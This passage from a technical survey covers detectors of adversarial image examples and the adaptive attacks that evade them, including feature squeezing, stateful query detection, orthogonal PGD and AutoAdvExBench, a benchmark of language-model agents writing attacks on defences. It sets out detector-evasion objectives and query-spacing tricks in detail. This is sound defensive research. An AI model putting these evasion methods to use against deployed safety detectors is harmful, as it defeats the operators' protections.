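Xu and colleagues set each threshold so that at most 5% of the clean images used for tuning scored above it. For 4-bit colour on CIFAR-10, the threshold was 0.793, so the detector would reject this image. Their best CIFAR-10 detector used the largest score from three squeezers, which required a threshold of 1.14. If 1.0 were the largest of the three scores, that detector would accept the image, even though squeezing had changed the predicted label.

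Harsher squeezing does not help, because it disturbs clean images too. With 1-bit colour on CIFAR-10, the threshold rose to 1.9997 and the detector caught only 1.3% of successful attack images.

The three-squeezer detector caught 84.5% of successful attack images on CIFAR-10 and wrongly rejected 4.9% of clean ones. It caught every image from the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 55% from BIM and 21% from FGSM. Xu and colleagues suspect that their squeezers handle small changes better than large ones. But FGSM changed no value in these images by more than about 4/255, half the usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10, so the detector is weak even well within that budget.

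Smooth changes are even harder to detect. If an attacker brightens a whole image by 20 steps, a pixel value of 100 becomes 120. Squeezing to 4 bits turns these values into 102 and 119, so 17 of the 20 steps remain. A median filter preserves the brightening exactly, except where values reach the top of the scale. A tint or slow colour gradient that fools the classifier will probably still fool it after squeezing.

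### The "Odds are Odd" test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used random noise as the harmless alteration. Noise alone seldom restores the correct label, so they checked whether it at least shifted the raw class scores towards the original class.

Let $y$ be the predicted class and $c$ any other class. The log-odds are the difference between their raw scores:

$$\ell_{y,c}(x)=z_c(x)-z_y(x)$$

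The test adds noise $\eta$ many times, averages the change in the log-odds, and standardises it using the average $\mu_{y,c}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{y,c}$ of the same change on clean images:

$$\bar g_{y,c}(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\ell_{y,c}(x+\eta)-\ell_{y,c}(x)\big]-\mu_{y,c}}{\sigma_{y,c}}$$

It flags the image if this value reaches the threshold for any class $c$.

Suppose a classifier gives an altered dog photograph a score of 12 for "ostrich" and 9 for "dog". When random noise is added to the photograph, the scores average 10.5 and 10. The label is still "ostrich", but the log-odds of "dog" against "ostrich" have risen from −3 to −0.5, a shift of 2.5. If noise shifts the same log-odds by an average of 0.5 on real ostrich photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised shift is (2.5 − 0.5)/0.5 = 4. A threshold of 3 would flag the image, and the direction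 of the shift suggests that the true class is "dog".

Roth and colleagues found that attack images on CIFAR-10 were farther from the nearest class boundary than natural images were, with average L2 distances of 0.37 and 0.27. Closeness to a boundary therefore doesn't explain why attack images are less stable under noise. They suggest an explanation based on how close an attack image is to its original. For PGD at 8/255, that distance was typically about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset. They argue that the attack has found a narrow cone of wrong answers in a region that mostly belongs to the original class, so noise tends to push the scores back towards that class.

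Against PGD, the test caught 99.1% of attack images on a CIFAR-10 Wide-ResNet, with 0.2% false positives. On five ImageNet classifiers (ImageNet is a large dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes), it caught at least 99.6%, with false-positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. Roth and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which optimised each image over 100 noisy copies so that the classifier would still give the wrong label when noise was added. Detection on the Wide-ResNet fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false positives. Even this result was too optimistic, because researchers later exposed flaws in the test by running PGD with an objective designed for it, as *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes.

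The explanation also depends on the attack image staying close to the original. Roth and colleagues say that the anomalies appear particularly when an attack optimises its change under a norm limit. A style attack, which changes the mean and spread of a network's feature channels and decodes the result into an image, can change every pixel by a large amount. In that case there is no obvious reason why noise would push the scores back towards the original class, so style attacks are a natural test of the method.

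### Editing inessential styles

Some changes to what an image shows should not change its label. A face classifier, for example, should give the same name whether or not the person is smiling. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020) built a detector on this idea in *Adversarial Detection by Latent Style Transformations*, using StyleGAN2, a generative model that produces realistic images from a list of numbers called a latent code.

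The detector first finds a latent code $w$ that reproduces the input image, using an encoder and then 700 steps of optimisation. It then moves the code along a direction $a_s$ that controls one inessential style, such as smiling:

$$\hat w=w+\gamma a_s$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the size of the edit. Wang and colleagues found the direction by fitting a logistic regression that separated the codes of, for instance, smiling and unsmiling faces. The generator turns each edited code back into an image, and the detector measures consistency, the fraction of edited copies that keep the input's label. Clean images scored close to 1 and attack images usually below 0.2.

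The detector sets its threshold from clean images alone. On MNIST, it caught 99.6% of Carlini-Wagner images and accepted 99.9% of clean ones. On high-resolution faces, it caught 92% and accepted 99.3%. It needs a separate generator for each kind of subject. Training the one for faces took about six days on eight data-centre graphics cards.

It is unclear how much of this success comes from the style edits. Encoding an image and generating it again can remove pixel noise even without edits to the code. In one demonstration, the classifier labelled every edited copy of the BIM attack images correctly, which suggests that the generator had failed to reproduce the attack. The method may therefore detect noise that the generator cannot reproduce, and Wang and colleagues tested it on attacks that add such noise.

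The generator can draw changes of expression, lighting or hair colour. If an attacker fools the classifier with such a change, the latent code can carry it into every edited copy, and adding a slight smile may not undo it. Wang and colleagues point out that attackers can use spatial distortions to bypass detectors that rotate the image. The same objection applies to the kind of harmless variation they chose themselves.

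### AEGIS

Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, combined many alterations in a detector published in June 2026. It makes ten copies of each image using random flips, small warps, brightness changes, motion blur, JPEG compression and masks that hide part of the picture. It then computes five instability scores:

- the share of copies whose label differs from the original image's label
- the share of copies that disagree with the most common label among the copies
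- two measures of how closely the image's activations match the average over the copies, one for early layers and one for middle layers
- the average entropy of the output probabilities, which is high when the classifier is unsure

The first two scores can differ considerably. If the classifier labels an image "ostrich" but labels seven of its ten copies "dog" and three "ostrich", the first score is 0.7 and the second is 0.3, because most of the copies agree with one another but not with the original.

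A small network converts the five scores into a verdict and an estimate of its uncertainty. AEGIS has a separate network trained on examples to recognise clean images and five types of attack. The table gives the AUROC for each type on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.961 |
| PGD | 0.942 |
| Adversarial patch (a conspicuous altered region) | 0.910 |
| Functional (changes to texture, material or context) | 0.894 |
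| Geometric (rotation, scaling or warping) | 0.883 |

The ordering fits the method's assumptions. AEGIS treats small warps as harmless, so it has to distinguish an attacker's warp from the warps it applies itself. If the attacker's warp produces a wrong label that survives further small warps, the instability scores look normal. They also look normal if the attacker changes the texture in a way that survives blur and compression.

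The separate network had trained on geometric attacks, so even the 0.883 does not measure how well instability reveals such attacks when they are unfamiliar. Removing the instability scores lowered the overall AUROC only from 0.921 to 0.887, while removing the trained network lowered it to 0.875. The account of the training is also hard to follow, because Boughdiri and colleagues write that the final network trains only on clean images, yet it sorts inputs into six categories, five of which contain attacks. Their "zero-day" test gave an AUROC of 0.865, but it combined PGD with rotation and scaling, two kinds of attack that the system had already seen separately. The reported tests all use attacks on a classifier, and none use attacks designed to keep the instability scores low.

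### Stateful detection

Black-box attackers often have to send many queries. Some attacks add slightly different noise to the same image hundreds of times and estimate a gradient from how the output changes. Others move along the boundary between two classes in small steps. A long run of nearly identical images is suspicious, even though each query may look normal on its own.

A stateful detector stores a compact record of each query and compares new queries with the stored records. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version that kept a separate history for each user and banned accounts that sent too many similar images. An attacker can get around the bans by opening more accounts. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, an average of 2 to 21 accounts was enough, depending on the attack.

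Blacklight, a later system, compares queries from all users. It rounds pixel values to levels 50 brightness steps apart, divides the image into overlapping segments, and computes a hash of each segment, a short code that changes completely if any rounded value changes. It keeps 50 of these codes as the image's fingerprint and rejects a query if its fingerprint shares too many codes with an earlier one. Blacklight stopped every standard attack that Feng and colleagues tried, but it also rejects harmless images that resemble each other, such as successive frames from a security camera.

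Lee, Fang and Chang (June 2026) tried to separate the two cases in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. Their system first groups similar queries, using coarser rounding than Blacklight's and a secret random offset that makes it hard for attackers to work out where the rounding boundaries lie. For each group of at least 15 queries, it then tracks the classifier's probability for the class predicted on the first query. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so this probability tends to drift. The system checks for dependence between successive values with the standard Ljung–Box test and flags the group if the p-value is below 0.025.

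For each of five attacks, Lee, Fang and Chang hid the first 50 queries among 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera frames. They compared the system with Blacklight, using both its default settings and settings tuned for accuracy. The table gives the averages.

| System | CIFAR-10: attack queries caught | CIFAR-10: false positives | ImageNet: attack queries caught | ImageNet: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
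| Blacklight, default | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-phase system | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

This is a clear improvement, but 6% is still high. If it is the share of clean queries that the system flags, 7,000 clean queries produce about 420 false alarms alongside 50 real ones. The test also shuffled the camera frames, which would hide any natural drift in their probabilities. A second experiment avoided this by using successive frames. The two-phase system flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 harmless ones on each dataset, whereas Blacklight, at its default settings, flagged 197 of the harmless sequences on CIFAR-10 and 190 on ImageNet.

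Stateful detectors can't help against an attacker who builds the image on a substitute model and submits it once, because there is no series of similar queries to find. The attacks on commercial vision-language models that used CLIP as a substitute could work this way.

### Whether evasion requires heavy noise

Feng and colleagues evaded Blacklight by first probing it to learn how different two queries must be to avoid rejection, then spacing their queries accordingly. On CIFAR-10, their versions of six standard attacks succeeded on 81% to 99% of images, while the original attacks had succeeded on none. They estimate that the extra queries would cost an attacker only $1 to $18 on commercial services.

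Lee, Fang and Chang tested two of these six adaptive attacks against the first phase of their system, using 20 images from each dataset and a limit of 50,000 queries. Neither attack succeeded on any image. This does not match their statement that the adaptive attack produces adversarial examples, but only by adding so much noise that it defeats its own purpose.

The zero is weak evidence that the new system is secure, because the same two attacks also scored 0% against Blacklight on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues' versions had reached 82% and 98%, using only about 1,600 and 3,300 queries on average. The two teams' attack settings may differ, but the test still failed to reproduce a known break of the older system.

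The claim about noise also does not distinguish between changes to the queries and changes to the final image. Avoiding detection requires queries that differ from one another, but the damage comes from the final image, which can be much cleaner than the queries that led to it. Feng and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the final image stayed within a small norm budget. Evading the two-phase system required about twice as much noise in the queries as evading Blacklight, which may well make the search slower or less accurate but does not by itself make the final image noisy.

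Feature squeezing prompted a similar argument in 2017. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) fooled a classifier protected by 1-bit colour squeezing on every MNIST image they tried. The average L2 change was 3.86, compared with 1.38 without squeezing. Xu and colleagues ran the same team's attack on their full MNIST detector. It succeeded on 68% of images when they set no limit on the change, but on only 1% when no pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They argued that many of the larger changes produced suspicious or unrecognisable digits.

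The defence works if an attack has to make the digit unrecognisable to succeed, but not if a larger change leaves the digit readable. Lee, Fang and Chang's reply depends on the assumption that the attacker must keep the final image within a small distance of the original. An attacker who may warp, recolour or restyle the image can make large pixel changes without adding any noise.

Such changes can also disrupt query matching. On CIFAR-10, the two-phase system rounds values to levels 80 steps apart and treats a query as similar if more than 33 of 45 sampled segments match earlier ones. Suppose an attacker brightens an image by 20 steps between two queries. If pixel values are spread evenly, a quarter of them move to a new level. In a perfectly flat image, all 20 values in a segment move together, so about 34 of the 45 segments still match, just above the threshold. If the values in each segment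 were unrelated, the chance of a segment matching would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Real photographs fall between these extremes, so many brightened copies could go undetected in the first phase, and the second phase examines only the groups that the first one finds.

Feng and colleagues found that disguising queries by randomly rotating, shifting and zooming them rarely helped standard attacks, because the random changes also spoiled the information the attacker needed from the answers. This is less of a problem for an attacker who searches directly over brightness, rotation or style, because the differences between queries are what the attacker wants to test. Neither team tested such a search.

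## Attacking the classifier and the detector together

An attacker who knows about a detector must make the classifier give the wrong label while keeping the detector's suspicion score below the threshold. PGD and other standard attacks pursue only the wrong label, so the detector may flag their images even when a slightly different image would fool both. An adaptive attack searches for that image directly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* adds the rule that the attacker designs the attack after the defender has fixed every detail of the defence, and can adapt it again if the defender then changes something.

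### One objective for two models

Let $s(x')$ be the detector's suspicion score, $\tau$ its threshold and $t$ the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the image in the norm ball $B(x,\varepsilon)$ that minimises

$$L(f(x'),t)+\lambda\,\max\big(s(x')-\tau,\;0\big)$$

The first term is small when the classifier $f$ outputs $t$. The second term is zero when the detector accepts the image, and it grows as the score rises above the threshold. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. If the attacker can compute gradients for both models, PGD can minimise this sum as easily as any other loss.

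Carlini and Wagner built objectives of this kind in 2017. The kernel density detector rejects images that have few training images near them in feature space, so they penalised low density $\hat K$ with the term

$$\max\big(-\log \hat K(x')-m,\;0\big)$$

They set $m$ to the median of $-\log\hat K$ over the training images, so the penalty became zero once the attack image lay in a more crowded neighbourhood than half of the training images did. They ran an ordinary attack first and started the joint attack from its result, which let them use a different weight in each stage.

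When the detector is itself a neural network, the attacker can merge it with the classifier. Suppose the classifier gives raw scores $Z(x)_i$ for $N$ classes, and the detector gives a raw score $D(x)$ that is positive when it rejects the image. Carlini and Wagner defined a classifier with one extra class, "adversarial":

$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z(x)_i & \text{if } i\le N\\ (D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z(x)_j & \text{if } i=N+1\end{cases}$$

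If the highest ordinary score is 10, the extra class scores 14 and wins when $D(x)=0.4$, but scores 6 and loses when $D(x)=-0.4$. This works as long as the highest ordinary score is positive. Any existing attack can target class $t$ in the merged classifier, and if it succeeds, the image has fooled both networks.

The form of the objective matters a great deal. One of the ten detectors in Carlini and Wagner's study, Feinman and colleagues' uncertainty check, switches off random units in the network (a technique called dropout) and measures how much the output varies. It still caught 60% of the attack images made with the merged objective. The variation was computed from output probabilities, which range over several orders of magnitude, so no single weight could balance it against the raw class scores. Carlini and Wagner then dropped the detector's score from the objective. They sampled several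 copies of the network with different units switched off and looked for an image that every copy labelled $t$. The outputs for such an image hardly vary, so the detector accepts it. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, so a test that used only the merged objective would have overstated how well the detector works.

### When the two gradients conflict

In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explained why weighted sums so often fail. The attacker has a limited budget of pixel changes and can easily use too much of it on one condition. The image may then pass the detector while the classifier still labels it correctly, or fool the classifier while the detector still flags it. They call this "perturbation waste". A suitable $\lambda$ would prevent it, but the attacker doesn't know the right value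 in advance, and that value may change during the search.

Their first remedy works on one condition at a time. At each step, the attack follows the classifier's gradient if the image is not yet classified as $t$, and the detector's gradient if it is. The attack doesn't keep optimizing for a misclassification it has already achieved, and it needs no $\lambda$.

Steps for one model can still undo progress on the other. Write $a$ for the gradient of the classification loss and $b$ for the gradient of the suspicion score. The attacker wants to lower both quantities, but if $a$ and $b$ point in roughly opposite directions, every step that lowers one raises the other. The second remedy removes the conflicting part of each gradient before taking a step:

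$$a_\perp=a-\frac{a\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\,b \qquad\qquad b_\perp=b-\frac{a\cdot b}{a\cdot a}\,a$$

The attack steps along $-a_\perp$ when the label still has to change and along $-b_\perp$ when the suspicion score still has to fall. Because $a_\perp$ is perpendicular to $b$, a small step along it leaves the suspicion score almost unchanged.

An image with only two pixels might have gradients $a=(4,2)$ for the classification loss and $b=(-3,1)$ for the suspicion score. Their dot product is −10, so the gradients conflict. For very small $\alpha$, the step $-\alpha a$ lowers the classification loss by $20\alpha$ but raises the suspicion score by $10\alpha$. The formula gives $a_\perp=(4,2)+(-3,1)=(1,3)$. The step $-\alpha a_\perp$ lowers the loss by only $10\alpha$ but leaves the suspicion score unchanged.

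If the two gradients are exactly opposed, $a_\perp$ is zero and no small step can help one condition without harming the other. Standard L∞ PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient value, which would turn $(1,3)$ into $(1,1)$, so the step would no longer be at a right angle to the other gradient. Under the usual notation, the update rule printed in the paper swaps the two gradients inside the projection. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), which describes adversarial training for detectors, repeats the rule in the same form.

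Bryniarski and colleagues tried both remedies on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The first plants hidden weak spots in the classifier during training, so that attacks move towards them and leave a recognisable trace. The second trains another network on the classifier's activations. The third compares the classifier with a copy that receives a wavelet-transformed image, and the fourth examines the sequence of differences between neighbouring pixels. The table gives the share of images that reached the attacker's chosen label and passed the detector, with the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images. Each pixel could change by at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255.

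| Detector | Original evaluation | Orthogonal steps | One condition at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted weak spots | 2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Network on activations | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83% |
| Wavelet copy | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% |
| Neighbouring pixels | 3% | 98.8% | not run |

At a perturbation size of about 8/255, the orthogonal attack succeeded on every image against all four detectors. Even if the operator had rejected half of all clean images, the better of the two attacks would still have succeeded on 62% to 98% of images. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the pixel detector's original decision rule with a small neural network, so the result for that detector applies more to its features than to the exact published system.

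Neither remedy is always better. Against the detector network that reads activations, the simpler method did more than twice as well at the small budget. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying the orthogonal attack to new defences without considering whether it fits.

### Ten detectors in 2017

In the 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers, nearly all of which had tested them only on fixed images. They considered three attackers. The first doesn't know that a detector exists, so this is a fixed-image test. The second knows everything, including the detector's weights. The third knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have its weights or the exact training data.

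Even against the first attacker, six of the detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, because the Carlini-Wagner attack was stronger than the ones in the original tests. The second attacker beat all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two made a real difference only on simple datasets. The table shows how much the attacker had to change images, on average, to fool both models.

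| Detector | Dataset | L2 change, no detector | L2 change, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network on pixels | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Network on activations | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

A change of 3.8 on MNIST begins to be noticeable. The CIFAR-10 images remained indistinguishable from the originals, even those changed about five times as much as usual to evade the dropout detector. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and called randomisation the most promising direction for later work.

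The third attacker did nearly as well as the second, so keeping a detector's weights secret gives little protection. Against the detector network that reads activations, the attacker trained a separate copy on different data and attacked that instead. The resulting images fooled the real detector 84% of the time. Raising their confidence increased this to 98% but required a 28% larger change to the images. Against the kernel density detector, 5% of the training data was enough for the attack to work.

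One of the failed detectors relied on a real difference between clean and attack images that has nothing to do with attacks in general. It used principal component analysis, which separated the two very well on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner found that the pixels at the border of an MNIST image are almost always exactly zero, and that attacks made them slightly positive. An attacker could evade the detector by leaving those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference disappeared.

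### Thirteen defences in 2020

Researchers responded to the criticism by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Almost no defence papers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen of these better-tested defences from recent machine-learning conferences, including detectors, input transformations and new ways of training a classifier. They gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence and kept to the kind of norm limit for which its designers had claimed robustness. All thirteen were much weaker than their papers had reported.

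The problem was seldom a lack of tools. Designers had often reused an attack that had beaten some earlier defence, or written an objective that didn't express what the attacker needed. The "Odds are Odd" test is the clearest example. It adds noise to an image and measures how far the raw scores shift from the predicted class $y$ towards some other class $c$. That shift is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[z_c(x+\eta)-z_y(x+\eta)\big]+\big[z_y(x)-z_c(x)\big]$$

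The first part is large if noise tends to change the label. The second is large if the classifier is unusually confident before the noise. Carlini-Wagner images lie close to a class boundary, so their first part is large. PGD images have a large second part because PGD keeps pushing the wrong class's score up. Roth and colleagues' own adaptive attack reduced only the first part, so their test still caught most of its images.

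An evasive image should be about as confident and about as stable as a normal one. Tramèr and colleagues achieved this by copying a normal one. They picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

so that the whole list of raw scores matched, not just the winning label. This always fooled the classifier, and the test caught only 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When they also averaged this objective over the noise, the test caught none.

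Matching the features of a clean image also works on other detectors, because any statistic that a detector computes from those features will look normal. One example is a generative classifier with a detection step, which used three networks and four scoring terms. On CIFAR-10, it classified images from features that an ordinary network had extracted, and an attack that matched those features succeeded every time.

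The most convincing of the defences used a separate detector for each class, all adversarially trained. Tramèr and colleagues expected it to withstand attack. Its designers had already written a sensible adaptive attack, which first fooled the classifier and then raised the acceptance scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes. But only the detector for the class that the classifier predicts examines the image, so raising the other detectors' scores does not help. A corrected attack that targeted each wrong class in turn cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. In a second version of the defence, in which the detectors also choose the label, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. Neither version was completely broken, and more steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

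Another detector required that an image's label stay the same under random noise and that an attack be able to change the label in a few steps. The second check catches images pushed too far into the wrong class. The designers' own adaptive attack combined four loss terms, which made it very hard to optimise. A much simpler attack succeeded by making a high-confidence adversarial image and then searching along the straight line back to the original for a point that passed both checks.

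Testers can run several adaptive attacks on each image and count the system as fooled if any of them succeeds. AutoAttack combines its four attacks this way, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends doing so. Suppose two attacks each fool a system on 60 of 100 images, and at least one of them succeeds on 85. Robust accuracy is then at most 15%, while either attack alone would give an estimate of 40%.

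In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues wrote that no defence yet satisfactorily combined scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

### Two detectors from late 2026

Newer papers do attack their own detectors. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and train a second copy of it, the verifier, to check its answers. An image's suspicion score is 1 minus the probability the verifier gives to the class the classifier predicted. Each class has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of clean images exceed it.

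The verifier trains on images designed to fool both it and the classifier. For each training image, PGD searches for a change that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong label and stops the verifier from outputting the correct one. A third term in the attack's loss makes the image's activations resemble those of real members of the wrong class, using a stored "signature" of each class's most informative activations. The verifier then learns to give these images their original labels.

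The table shows bypass rates for attacks that target both the classifier and the detector. The bypass rate is the share of successful attack images that the detector accepts. The last column gives the lowest rate among four older detectors, including softmax confidence and a simplified Mahalanobis distance, each attacked through its own score.

| Dataset | Verifier, L∞ 8/255 | Verifier, L2 3.0 | Best older detector, L∞ 8/255 |
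|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.9% | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 37.6% | 99.7% |

This clearly improves on the older detectors, but an attacker still gets past the verifier more than half the time. Two other L∞ attacks gave almost the same rates as PGD, but this offers limited reassurance because both stay in the same L∞ ball and one finishes with the same kind of PGD steps.

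The L2 results are harder to interpret. On 32×32 images, an L2 budget of 3.0 is six times the usual one and well above 1.74, the largest L2 change possible inside the 8/255 ball. The verifier may have failed because the changes were unfamiliar or because they were bigger. Image size may also explain why the STL-10 results are so different. If those images kept their original 96×96 size, the 8/255 ball would allow L2 changes of up to 5.2, and a budget of 3.0 would be comparatively small.

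Training the verifier on attacks aimed at it improves detection, but the signatures don't. In one comparison, removing that training raised the bypass rate from 53.8% to 99.8%. A verifier trained without signatures had a lower bypass rate on CIFAR-10 than one trained with them (51.1% compared with 57.2%), though it was less accurate on clean images.

A detector that reads a classifier's internal signals stops working when somebody replaces the classifier. The other detector, from *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026), addresses this problem. It takes features from four stages of the classifier and treats them as the nodes of a small graph, with stronger links between more similar features. A graph network then computes a suspicion score from the graph. When the classifier changes, the graph network stays the same, and small adapters learn to translate the new classifier's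 features into a form the graph network can use.

The detector was tested with attacks that maximise the classifier's loss minus the detector's loss, giving both equal weight. Its average AUROC across three datasets and three changes of classifier was 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier.

| Detector-aware attack | Steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.836 |
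| PGD | 20 | 0.874 |
| Carlini-Wagner style | 40 | 0.885 |
| PGD with adaptive step size | 100 | 0.912 |

The longer the attack searches, the easier its images are to detect. A longer search should help the attacker, so this suggests that the extra steps are optimizing the wrong thing. The cause is probably the objective. The classifier's loss has no upper limit, so the attack keeps gaining by raising the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer, while the detector's term can add very little once the image passes the detector. This looks like perturbation waste, and the test included neither of the remedies from 2021.

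The verifier experiments give another reason for doubt. An older detector tested there, a logistic regression on the classifier's activations, fell to an AUROC of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 under direct attack. GraphRectify also uses the classifier's activations and trains only on images aimed at the classifier, yet its AUROC on the same dataset was 0.915. It is hard to see why using a graph network would make so large a difference. The figure of 0.877 is best treated as an upper limit, since a better attack would probably lower it. The comparison between transferring a detector and training a new one may still hold.

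### Attacks written by AI agents

Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, which is one reason so many papers contain weak ones. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate the task, since no single strategy had worked on all thirteen defences they studied. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) described a program that assembles attacks from reusable parts and tunes them to each defence. In tests on 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten and did about as well or better on the other 14.

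A language model can go further, because it can read the defence's code and write a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 75 implementations of defences. Researchers had published 51 of them with their papers, and the other 24 were tidy versions written for a self-study course. The agent received the code, 1,000 images and a pixel budget, and had to return altered images. It succeeded if the defence's accuracy fell below half of its normal value.

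The best agent on the course exercises, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of 24. The same agent broke only six of the 51 real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on real code, with 11 of 51, but worse on the exercises, with 13 of 24. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the real ones, so Carlini and colleagues had built an agent that worked through four stages. The counts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show where it got stuck:

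- It got 31 of the 51 defences to run as a function from an image to class probabilities.
- It made 22 of those differentiable, so that it could compute gradients.
- For 13, a single gradient step produced adversarial examples.
- For 11, a full PGD attack succeeded.

Most failures came before the attack itself began. Many defences transform or reject images with code that has no gradient, and the agent failed to find a useful substitute. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't contain. Giving the agent a published paper that explained how to break the defence hardly helped. People struggle with this code too; after a few hours of work on each of 211 suitable papers, Carlini and colleagues could run the defences from only 46.

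Those agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so they were a cheap first test even at a modest success rate. The models date from early 2025 at the latest and are far weaker than those available in late 2026, so their scores are a baseline and don't show what agents can do now. The benchmark also covers only L∞ attacks, and an agent that solved it would not necessarily be good at inventing attacks that warp an image or change its style.

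### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a short proof that any detector robust at distance $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ and never rejects an input. A good detector would therefore be a much greater achievement than it appears, though repeated failures to build one don't prove that it is impossible.

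Let $h$ be a classifier and detector combined, so that $h$ gives each image either a label or the answer "reject". Call $h$ robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on an image $x$ with correct label $y$ if it meets two conditions:

- $h(x)=y$, so the system accepts the clean image and labels it correctly.
- For every image $\hat x$ with $d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon$, $h(\hat x)$ is either $y$ or "reject".

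We can build a new classifier $c$ from $h$. Given an image $\hat x$, $c$ first runs $h$. If $h$ gives a label, $c$ outputs that label. If $h$ rejects the image, $c$ searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $h$ accepts, and outputs the label $h$ gives it. If $h$ accepts none of them, $c$ guesses.

The claim is that $c$ is correct for every $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. If $h$ accepts $\hat x$, it must label it $y$, because $\hat x$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If $h$ rejects $\hat x$, the search must find at least one image that $h$ accepts, because $x$ itself is accepted and lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$.

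The search might stop at some other accepted image $x'$ instead, and this is where the triangle inequality comes in. It states that going from $x$ to $x'$ directly is never longer than going by way of $\hat x$:

$$d(x,x')\;\le\; d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

So $x'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and within that distance $h$ outputs only $y$ or "reject". Since $h$ accepted $x'$, $h$ must have labelled it $y$, so $c$ outputs $y$. This argument applies to each image separately, so the robust accuracy of $c$ at $\varepsilon/2$ is at least that of $h$ at $\varepsilon$.

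Suppose an attacker alters a dog photograph so that the detector rejects it. The new classifier searches near the altered photograph for an image the detector accepts. It may find the original or a third version, but if the detector is as good as its designers claim, every accepted image that close has the label "dog". Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

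The search makes $c$ impractically slow, since nobody has an efficient way to examine every image in a ball. Tramèr argues that such a classifier would still be significant, because nobody knows how to build one this robust even with unlimited time at prediction. The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Tramèr acknowledges that this argument rests on current knowledge and could turn out to be wrong.

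Reviewers can check a detector's claim at $\varepsilon$ by comparing it with the best robust classifier at $\varepsilon/2$. Tramèr converts the claim to a robust accuracy by subtracting the false-positive rate, the ordinary classification error and the share of missed attacks from 100%. The table shows some of the results.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best known classifier at half the budget |
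|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and dropout | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| "Odds are Odd" | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

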